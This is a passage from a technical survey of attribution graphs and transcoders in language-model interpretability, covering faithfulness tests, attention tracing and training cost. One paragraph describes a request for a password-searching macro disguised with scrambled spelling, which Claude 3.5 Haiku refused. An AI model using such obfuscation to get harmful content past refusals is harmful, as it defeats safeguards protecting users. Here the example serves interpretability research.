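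SAEs did not show how a model computed a feature. For MLP layers, the weights between transcoder features do show this, as in the circuits that Dunefsky and colleagues traced. Swapping Texas features for California features confirmed one such step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The redesign removed this fault for MLP layers, provided the transcoder is accurate on the prompt being studied.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also reduced the repetition of features from layer to layer, which persists in per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The merging extends beyond the Copenhagen prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last, and most fall somewhere in between. Both kinds of transcoder still have near-duplicates within a layer, such as the three features for the word "Digital" in the acronym example.

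### Splitting, missing activity and work by hand

Near-duplicate features within a layer are a sign of feature splitting, which the redesign did not fix. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some. The features also became narrower as the CLT grew. A smaller CLT would have broader features but would capture less of the model's activity, so choosing a dictionary size involves the same trade-off as it did with SAEs.

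Splitting now also affects claims about mechanisms. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues studied how models find a rhyme for "bent". The graphs contained features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for "-ent" itself. The researchers could not tell whether the model really combines several rough clues or the transcoder split one rhyme feature into pieces.

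Absorption also remains possible. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. A reader would look for the general city feature in the graph for a prompt about New York and not find it.

CLTs still miss much of the model's activity. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for training CLTs, reports that its CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in what they reconstruct. Their graphs have a replacement score of about 0.8, so even in these small models, about a fifth of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

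Averages like these don't show the worst cases. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro that searches a computer for passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitalization to disguise the request. Claude refused, and refusal features were active just before its reply. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. The CLT probably did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. Jailbreak researchers often work with such text.

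A person still has to label and group the nodes left after pruning, often hundreds of them joined by tens of thousands of edges. Grouping also makes prompts hard to compare, because each one may activate a different subset of related features. Labels can be wrong even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of the text around its strongest examples. When they plotted its activity over all two-digit sums, they saw it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Labels for features related to refusal can't be checked this way, because there is no complete set of inputs to test.

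### What the graphs leave out

With attention frozen, a graph cannot show why information moved from one token to another, and sometimes that is the part that matters most. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Researchers already know how small attention-only models do this:

1. One attention head adds to the position of "Sally" the information that the token before it was "Aunt".
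2. At the second "Aunt", another head, called an induction head, looks for a position that followed the same word earlier and finds "Sally".
3. That head copies "Sally" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

An attribution graph takes the result of the second step as given. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. It did not show why the model attended to that word, or that the first "Aunt" mattered. Earlier methods could explain this behaviour in small models, so the new method is worse in this respect.

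The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question, where the missing explanation is harder to guess. The researchers asked in what year World War II ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Claude answered B. According to the graph, it did so because a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" was active, which doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945. The researchers investigated further by hand and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They suspect that attention uses these features to find the right letter, but they call much of this conjecture. Another possibility is that the model links each letter to its option with a shared tag and uses the tag to look up the letter.

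Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central. They found many other prompts on which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

Standard graphs also leave out inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features in the Michael Jordan case. A researcher who already suspects that an inactive feature matters can easily add it to the graph. But the graphs are supposed to help people who have no hypothesis yet, and a CLT has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active if one active feature were switched off, but they had not yet tried this.

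### Matching outputs and matching steps

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model uses the same internal steps as the original. Two programs can sort a list correctly with different algorithms, and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a transcoder can differ from an MLP layer in the same way. SAEs carried less of this risk because they only describe activations. A poor SAE may be hard to use, but it does not mislead anyone about how the model computed those activations. Moving to transcoders let researchers describe a model's steps, but it also made it possible to describe the wrong ones. Olah admits that he underestimated this risk at the time.

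Many tests cannot detect the problem because they compare only outputs. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator with transcoders and generated images from 512 prompts. The images kept their overall composition and style but lost fine detail. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) used CLTs in an image classifier. Accuracy held up when the CLTs replaced only the later layers but fell when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

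Researchers sometimes conclude more from such tests than the tests support. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a replacement model that chose the same next token as the original 0.6-billion-parameter model 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes from this that a poor transcoder was not the reason certain circuits did not appear in that model. The agreement makes a poor transcoder less likely, but a replacement model can reach the same token through different steps.

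### Testing the steps by disturbing them

A better test changes something inside the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues did this for 20 prompts, switching off the features in each graph one at a time. For each pair of features, they compared the graph's estimate of the earlier feature's influence on the later one with the measured change in the later one. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.72. The graphs were therefore fairly good at predicting which effects would be large.

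The test behind this figure is easier to pass than it looks. It uses absolute values, so it does not show whether the graph correctly distinguishes promotion from suppression. It also keeps the attention patterns frozen, as in the case studies, which probably raises the correlation.

A second experiment compared the local replacement model with the original more broadly. The researchers made the same change at one token position in both models, for example by altering an earlier feature or adding a random vector. They then measured how far each model's later activations moved from their undisturbed values. One layer after the change, the two movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the two movements have the same length, the two figures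 fit together:

$$\text{normalised error} = 2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

The results are thus compatible with predictions of about the right size that miss the true direction by about 37 degrees.

The differences compound from layer to layer. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, and the predicted size can become very wrong. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since normalisation in the original model can dampen a growing disturbance.

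Larger CLTs reconstructed activations better but were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in size, so tuning a transcoder for reconstruction may not make it more faithful. PLTs gave broadly similar results for direction. Their error was smaller one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster than in CLTs. This test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer either kind.

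These results seem to conflict with the many successful interventions in the case studies. This may be partly because the case studies used less demanding tests. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked whether other groups became stronger or weaker, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues say their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

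### A transcoder that memorises

Olah built a toy example to show how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. The original layer outputs the absolute value of each number it receives. Two ReLU units per number are enough, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and a transcoder trained on random inputs learns just these units. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that responded to this input and produced the full output for it. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on that input.

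The original layer does not treat that input specially, so the transcoder has memorised something the model has not. The sparsity penalty rewards this because one active feature replaces three. Suppose the new feature computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and adds the result to the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the third number falls to 0.9, the correct output is (1, 1, 0.9), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Its first output depends on the third input, unlike in the original layer.

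A layer's Jacobian is the table of slopes that records how each output responds to a small change in each input. When Olah trained the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output, the memorising feature disappeared. He describes all this as very preliminary. Real training text contains many repeated passages, so the problem could also arise outside the toy model, but the toy model does not show how common it is.

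### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

An ordinary transcoder can differ from the original model's computation only within a single layer, because it has to reproduce that layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature that reads at layer 1 can help produce the output of layer 10, which leaves more room to skip the original model's intermediate steps.

In the Copenhagen example, Ameisen and colleagues noticed that the PLT graph shows a group of Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other in later layers. The CLT graph merges the chain of Copenhagen features, so it doesn't show this exchange. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph is shorter and easier to read but wrong about the steps. The PLT graph alone cannot prove that the model works this way, since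 PLTs are approximations too.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study listed at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines this problem in a model whose steps are known. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it tests whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*, where each input is either 1 or −1:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

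$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The first layer computes *e* to *h*, and the second computes the answer *i*. If *a* and *c* are 1 while *b* and *d* are −1, then *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1. If *c* and *d* are equal, only *e* is 1, and *i* is 0. The network cannot give the answer without the second layer's neuron.

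PLTs recovered both steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations with a positive answer, and wrote both the intermediate results and the answer. Other first-layer features handled the remaining combinations. The CLT had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table, so its graph would show the inputs leading directly to the answer.

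The penalty makes this shortcut cheap. Consider the input above, for which *e*, *g* and *i* all equal 1, and let the activations and the constant *c* in the penalty also be 1. The joined decoder vectors of a CLT feature that writes all three results have length √3:

$$\text{separate features for } e,\ g \text{ and } i:\quad 3\lambda\tanh(1) \approx 2.28\,\lambda$$

$$\text{one feature that writes all three}:\quad \lambda\tanh(\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.94\,\lambda$$

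PLTs could merge *e* and *g* but would still need a feature in the second layer for *i*, for a total of about 1.65λ. Only the CLT can avoid the penalty for the second step, through the same reduction in penalty that lets it merge repeated features.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in comparable PLTs the number was about the same in every layer. On a few dozen prompts for Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the output in CLT graphs, while features at all depths contributed in PLT graphs. Both findings are consistent with the idea that CLTs shift computation into early features.

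The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites a well-known software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which are also active on other text. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" and also changed the verb form in an invented licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The experiment on the invented licence is good evidence that the verb features are real. However, nobody knows the model's full mechanism, so memorisation may still mainly explain the prediction, as the CLT graph suggested.

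The toy result also may not fully carry over to larger models. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is easy to build, whereas a language model may have far too many for such shortcuts to work. In the image model studied by Chatzoudis and colleagues, features at each layer accounted for most of that layer's own output on the tokens that represent parts of the image, so CLTs do not always shift computation to early layers. The cause of this shift is also uncertain. In one informal trial on a Qwen-3 model, adding a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

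### Shattered number geometry

At about the time the tracing method was published, Kantamneni and Tegmark published work that found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. The last digit, for example, corresponds to a position on a circle, so 9 lies next to 0. The CLT graphs for addition instead contain "lookup table" features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in this way. The training loss rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for preserving the relations between the vectors that carry it.

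The lookup features are not necessarily false, however. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the input to such a feature, before its threshold, is a sum of one term for each number. Call this input *S*(*x*, *y*). Then:

$$S(1,4) + S(2,3) = S(1,3) + S(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A feature therefore cannot recognise a sum without an intermediate step. The same limit applies to ordinary neurons, and some of those Kantamneni and Tegmark studied respond much like CLT features.

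Olah's note distinguishes the complaint that a transcoder uses the wrong mechanism from the complaint that it describes the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way. The second applies when many separate features accurately approximate a smooth curve, because the graph is then correct but does not show the general rule. For addition, the evidence does not settle which complaint applies.

### Features that copy neurons

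Another check is to compare transcoder features with the original neurons. Goodfire had already found a mismatch between the two in its study of year prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares them much more broadly, using 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Its criticism comes from within the field, as Piotrowski also co-wrote the *circuit-tracer* library.

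Many transcoder features closely copy a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they write. These "neuron features" are a small part of most dictionaries but account for a large share of the activity in late layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of feature activations.

The neuron features were also more faithful to the original layer. In late layers, they accounted for most of the agreement between its Jacobian and the transcoder's. They were also much more stable across training runs with different random starts. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, roughly 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second run, compared with about 9% of the others. The weights of the other features also stayed closer to their random starting values.

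The researchers then built a replacement model from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small trained correction. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a transcoder-based replacement, although it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but is not relevant to the model's behaviour.

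This is serious evidence against reading every feature in a graph as a part of the model, but it does not show that the remaining features are useless. Some of them recognised specific two-word phrases, which the neurons in ordinary models almost never did cleanly. The Jacobian test may also somewhat underrate them. Olah expects a faithful transcoder to match the Jacobian imperfectly if the model spreads concepts over many neurons, and the features for those concepts are the ones that would not look like neurons. But this does not explain why so few of these features reappeared in a second training run. The comparison covers transcoders for single layers, so the results may differ for CLTs.

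### How far interventions answer these problems

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers should test and refine with interventions or other methods. Defenders of the graphs do not claim that a graph alone proves anything. On this view, if a transcoder is unfaithful, researchers lose some time testing wrong hypotheses but do not reach false conclusions, because those hypotheses fail the test.

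This test works best for a step that the graph includes. The Sacramento result would have been very unlikely if the Texas features had played no part in the answer. But a successful test may confirm less than it seems to. With the features for the 6 in 36 + 59 suppressed, the model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6. When Ameisen and colleagues tried this, the model answered 91. The experiments support a separate path for the last digit, but not the simple account that this path adds the remaining digit to itself.

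Interventions help much less with a step that the graph omits, because the graph provides no hypothesis about it to test. In the Boolean example, a researcher who followed the CLT graph would suppress a first-layer feature, see the answer disappear and conclude that the graph was right. To expose the error, the researcher would have to break the link between the two layers, which the graph gives no reason to do. Comparing CLT and PLT graphs can suggest such a test, as it did with the software licence. The standard interventions miss changes in attention patterns, as the graphs do, because both hold those patterns fixed.

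| Fault | Status after the redesign | What interventions can do |
|---|---|---|
| No account of how the model computed a feature | Removed for MLP layers, one prompt at a time | Confirm or refute the steps in the graph |
| The same feature repeated in many layers | Reduced by CLTs, not by PLTs | Show whether the merged features hide a real step, if someone tests the link between layers |
| Feature splitting and absorption | Kept | Test a group of related features together, without showing that the group is complete |
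| Unreconstructed activity | Kept, but now visible as error nodes | Little, because an error node has no known cause or meaning |
| Labelling and grouping by hand | Kept | Catch some wrong labels |
| No explanation of why attention moved information | Added by freezing attention | Little while attention stays frozen |
| Important inactive features missing from the graph | Added by showing only active features | Test such a feature once someone suspects it |
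| Steps that differ from the original model's | Added by predicting computation | Expose false steps, but not reliably skipped ones |
| Shattered geometry | Added to accounts of computation; may be needless complexity and not error | Test single features, but not recover the general rule |

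## Second-round repairs to attention, architecture and cost

By the summer of 2025, researchers were already repairing the refined method. Some worked on attention, some on the form of the transcoder and some on the cost of training. Almost any change improves some number, so a team has to distinguish an extension, which lets the method explain more, from a patch, which only makes a fault harder to see. Three tests help with this:

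1. Does the change remove a fault that researchers had named in advance? "The graph can't show why the model attended to option B" is such a fault, and anyone can check later whether it is gone.
2. Does it improve a measure that training did not target? Training against a measure usually improves it, so that improvement alone proves little.
3. Does it let researchers explain prompts that they could not explain before?

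### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

The query-key (QK) part of an attention head determines how strongly the head attends to each earlier position, and the output-value (OV) part determines what it copies from there. Attribution graphs trace effects through the OV part but hold the attention pattern from the QK part fixed.

Anthropic's researchers first tried to treat attention as they had treated the MLP layers. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from 2025 by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an "attention replacement layer". The team trained this layer, which has many simple heads, to reproduce the outputs of one attention layer in the original model. Each new head was supposed to be one attention feature.

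The team hoped to answer most of six questions at once. The first two were whether a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads in a layer, as it spreads concepts over neurons, and whether it spreads one over several layers. The third was whether the place a head attends to and the information it copies belong together. The fourth and fifth were how many dimensions the QK and OV parts of a behaviour each need. The sixth was how the model forms its attention patterns.

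To keep the heads simple, the researchers looked for a penalty with the right incentives and settled on this form:

$$\text{penalty for one head} = \left(\|W_{QK}\|_{*}\,\|W_{OV}\|_{*}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The two matrices describe the head's QK and OV parts. The starred bars stand for the nuclear norm, which is small when a matrix responds to few directions. β has to lie between ½ and 1, as a small example shows. If each direction counts as 1 and β is 0.75, two unrelated rules, each with one QK direction and one OV direction, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads and (2 × 2)<sup>0.75</sup> ≈ 2.83 in a shared head, so separate heads are favoured. A single copying behaviour with two directions in each part has a penalty of 2.83 in one head. Splitting it into a head for each of the four pairings would raise the penalty to 4, so one head is favoured.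 With β below ½ the rules would merge, and with β above 1 the copying behaviour would split.

The training worked only partly. Some heads followed recognisable rules of the form "if this word came earlier and the current word is that one, predict a third", and others appeared to perform induction. But the results were always messy, and the team could not resolve its training difficulties. The layer was hard to scale to many heads, and there were many possible loss functions and settings. The researchers had no clear measure for comparing the resulting versions, so they also could not apply the second test. They still thought the approach could probably work, but not easily.

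### Narrower studies of attention

The team then studied the six questions separately. It trained multitoken transcoders, whose features can move from one token position to another using a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. In a transcoder with 100,000 features, trained on one layer of an 18-layer model, many features had readable attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. This supports the idea that models spread attention behaviours over several heads, although any restriction would probably have raised the error somewhat.

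In another experiment, the researchers trained one SAE jointly on what the heads in layers 4 and 10 copy. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error, so some attention features probably span layers. The researchers also found a continuous range between attention features that copy one dimension of information and those that copy many, rather than two distinct kinds.

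Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and added the SAE features to CLT graphs. The extra nodes showed the layer and token position at which information moved, but they made the graphs less readable than the team had hoped. Many resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess. The nodes also could not show why a head attended where it did, which was the most important fault to fix. Multitoken transcoders could not show this either, because they reuse the original attention patterns.

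To explain attention patterns, the researchers tried pairing each query feature with exactly one key feature. About a thousand induction features provided nearly all of the explanation, however many features the researchers added. The simplest version could not match the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A simpler approach succeeded a little later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published on 31 July, left the original heads alone and used SAE features to explain the scores those heads compute. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position (the query) by the residual stream at an earlier position (the key), with a fixed matrix in between. Each residual stream vector is approximately a sum of features, so the product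 splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i d_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j g_j d_j + r_k$$

$$\text{score} = x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j \left(d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with } r_q \text{ or } r_k$$

Here *x<sub>q</sub>* and *x<sub>k</sub>* are the two residual stream vectors, *f<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>* are feature activations at the two positions, and the *d*'s are decoder vectors. The remainders *r<sub>q</sub>* and *r<sub>k</sub>* contain the SAE's constant and its error. The terms add up exactly to the score. Softmax then turns the scores for all positions into weights that sum to 1.

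For the question about the end of World War II, the earlier graph showed only that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because it attended to option B. Kamath and colleagues found a small group of heads whose attention scores depend on "correct answer" features at the positions of the options. A constant term makes these heads attend to correct answers in general, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

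Suppose the "correct answer" feature has an activation of 2 on option B and 0 on the others, a "multiple-choice answer needed" feature has an activation of 3 at the final position, and the fixed product between them is 0.5. The pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to B's score. If the constant term adds 1, B scores 4 and the other options score 0, so softmax gives B a weight of about 0.96.

The researchers tested the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C, and they report that the results confirmed it. They could not fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

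Kamath and colleagues got an unexpected result when they asked the model to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits it, and others do so when it doesn't. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. These findings are stronger evidence for the method than the multiple-choice case, where the researchers already had most of the hypothesis.

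Their work on the "Aunt Sally" prompt shows that freezing attention can make an intervention look more powerful than it is. To stop the model from copying "Sally", they had to change the input to roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, but cannot do so when their attention patterns are frozen.

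An explanation of a head's score is useful only if a researcher knows which heads carried a given edge of the graph. In a transcoder graph, an edge can run through chains of heads in successive layers. If each layer has 10 heads, information can cross it in 11 ways, counting the direct route, so five layers offer 11<sup>5</sup> = 161,051 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The share of one head *h* in an edge is then

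$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \times \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are the activations of the source and target features, *v<sub>s</sub>* and *v<sub>t</sub>* are their decoder vectors, *O<sub>h</sub>V<sub>h</sub>* is the head's OV part, and the last factor is how strongly the head attends from the target's position to the source's.

Using SAEs has considerable drawbacks. They do not replace the MLP layers, so influence through those layers again depends on the prompt, a problem transcoders had solved. The researchers had tried two designs that kept transcoders, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Their method also does not automatically show why a head did not attend elsewhere, which can matter because more attention to one position leaves less for the others.

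### Complete Replacement Models

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, has tried to make attention sparse while keeping transcoders. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few heads are active at once, and each writes in only one direction. This method, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), closely resembles Anthropic's attention replacement layer, so the earlier difficulties were probably not fundamental.

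In an automated test, Lorsa's units were about as interpretable as SAE features, and some were cleaner versions of known behaviours such as induction. He et al. also report that Lorsa was better for finding circuits, especially for features that several original heads compute together. However, Jermyn et al. had found that attention features vary continuously in how many dimensions of information they copy, from one to many. Each Lorsa unit has a one-dimensional output, so it can copy only a small part of the information when a behaviour copies many dimensions. Lorsa may therefore split such behaviours across several units, much as SAEs split concepts.

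Many of Lorsa's parameters were also dead. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting values, because attention outputs use only a small part of the available space. Starting the units inside that part sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

OpenMOSS introduced Complete Replacement Models, which combine transcoders for the MLP layers with Lorsa for attention, on 12 February 2026 in notes on its software library *Llamascopium*. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that anyone could generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that each attention unit has its own node, which lists the features, and pairs of features, that led the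 unit to attend to another position. Kamath and colleagues give the same kind of explanation, but here the graph still contains transcoders.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the tool with the Dallas prompt. Transcoder graphs had already explained the main steps there, so the example adds detail but does not show that the tool can explain prompts where the older graphs failed. The multiple-choice and banana questions would be better tests.

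*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) changes the model instead of the method. It continues training a model until its attention uses fewer than 0.5% of the possible connections between tokens. Models of up to 7 billion parameters kept their performance on pretraining data, and the circuits behind some tasks had up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. But the modified model may reach its answers differently from the original. The approach could therefore suit a developer willing to release the modified model, but not someone who wants to know how an existing model works.

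### Comparing transcoder designs

Lindsey and colleagues found the modest lead of CLTs over PLTs in replacement score on GPT-2 small in a wider comparison of transcoder designs, published in August 2025. They trained each design on 100 million tokens and evaluated the resulting graphs on 260 prompts. To keep parameter counts roughly equal, they gave PLTs 131,072 features per layer and CLTs 32,768. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

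There was good reason to expect that a skip connection, the direct linear path in a skip transcoder, would give PLTs the benefits of CLTs with less compute. What a feature writes at one layer passes through the linear paths of later layers, so the feature indirectly contributes to their outputs too. On GPT-2, skip connections generally improved reconstruction but not the replacement score. This can happen because everything the linear path carries counts toward reconstruction, including errors from earlier layers, whereas only what came from features counts toward the replacement score. On Llama, skip connections did provide a net advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs, so testing only one of these models could have led to the wrong general conclusion.

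The researchers also fine-tuned skip transcoders end to end, which means putting all of them into the model at once and also rewarding them for matching its final predictions. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the original model's predictions (KL divergence) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Share of variance left unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

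Training for better predictions improved them, but the replacement score, which the team had hoped to raise, fell slightly. The transcoders may have learned to compensate for one another's errors without making more of the computation traceable. Lindsey and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as giving too little weight to reconstruction. *CLT-Forge* reports that training directly on the replacement score gave unstable, noisy results.

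The same distinction matters when comparing transcoders with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's replacement model built from neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but they had trained its linear correction partly on this measure. On replacement score, which they had not trained it on, DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons with 10 to 100 active units per token, but another family of transcoders did not. Neurons are therefore a serious alternative, but their closer match to the original model's predictions does not by itself show that they are a better basis for graphs.

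A common remedy for dead features is to add a term to the loss that keeps features active, which reduces the number of dead ones. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of improvement, because some of the revived features contribute nothing meaningful to the computation.

They had more success with a kind of CLT in which all features that write to a given layer share their decoder weights. It needs less computation than an ordinary CLT, and no more than PLTs with the same number of features. By itself it did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, but with a skip connection it came close to an ordinary CLT. The team did not yet know why the skip connection helped here.

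### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

None of these designs addresses shattered geometry, in which a transcoder turns a smooth relation into a table of separate cases. This happens partly because a transcoder feature always writes the same vector and can change only its strength. A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) replaces these fixed vectors with matrices:

$$\text{transcoder:}\quad \hat{y} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\qquad \text{MOLT:}\quad \hat{y} = \sum_i g_i(x)\, M_i\, x$$

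Both sums contain many terms, few of which are active on any given input. In a MOLT, *g<sub>i</sub>* determines whether transform *i* is active and how strongly, but the transform's output also depends on the input *x*.

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, and a layer turns each day into the next. A transcoder can do this with seven features, such as one that detects Monday and writes Tuesday. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because only one feature is active at a time. A MOLT can use a single matrix that rotates the circle by one seventh of a turn. This matrix works for all seven days and preserves their order, so it describes the general rule.

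However, a person has to understand what a matrix does, which is harder than labelling a direction. A large enough matrix could also contain a calculation too complicated for anyone to understand. Limiting each matrix to a few dimensions reduces this risk, but may bring back the separate cases.

In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed the advantages and disadvantages of MOLTs as an open question, and nobody had yet reproduced the approach on open models. OpenMOSS's *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024), an open-source library, has since added support for MOLTs, so other groups can try to reproduce it. The addition task would be a good test because researchers already have evidence of a circular structure there and could check whether a MOLT recovers it.

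### What cheaper training makes possible

*CLT-Forge* addresses the computing demands of CLTs without changing their design. Its developers trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers, using 300 million tokens of web text. Training took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. The developers believe theirs is the first open-source code to train CLTs on a model of this size, although Lindsey and colleagues had already reported results from CLTs for the same model.

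Three measures made the run practical. The software divides the features among the processors, so no single processor has to hold the whole dictionary. It compresses the model's stored activations, which reduced them from about 20 terabytes to around 4 but introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values. Once few enough features are active, it also skips the inactive ones when computing the output, an optimization that Ameisen and colleagues had only proposed.

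The dictionary is still far larger than the model it explains. With 16 layers, a feature has 8.5 decoder vectors on average, so roughly a million features need about 8.9 million decoder vectors of 2,048 numbers each. That comes to about 18 billion numbers, while the model has about 1 billion parameters.

The run also took longer than the arithmetic alone would suggest. At the speed Ameisen and colleagues assumed, the calculations would take one H100 about 20 hours, but the run used 8 × 17 = 136 processor-hours. Moving data and other overheads probably account for most of the difference, so a budget based only on the number of operations would be too low for such a run.

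A university group can now afford to train a CLT on a small model, but CLTs are still expensive for frontier models. The number of decoder vectors grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and each vector gets longer as the model gets wider. With the same 65,536 features per layer, a hypothetical model with 64 layers and vectors four times as long would need more than 1.1 trillion decoder parameters, about 61 times as many as the small model's CLT. A larger model would probably also need more features and more training text. Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 30 times as many features as the small model's CLT and was trained on more than 50 times as many tokens, yet it left over a fifth of the activity unreconstructed. Outsiders still cannot train a CLT on a closed model, whatever their budget.

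### Applying the three tests

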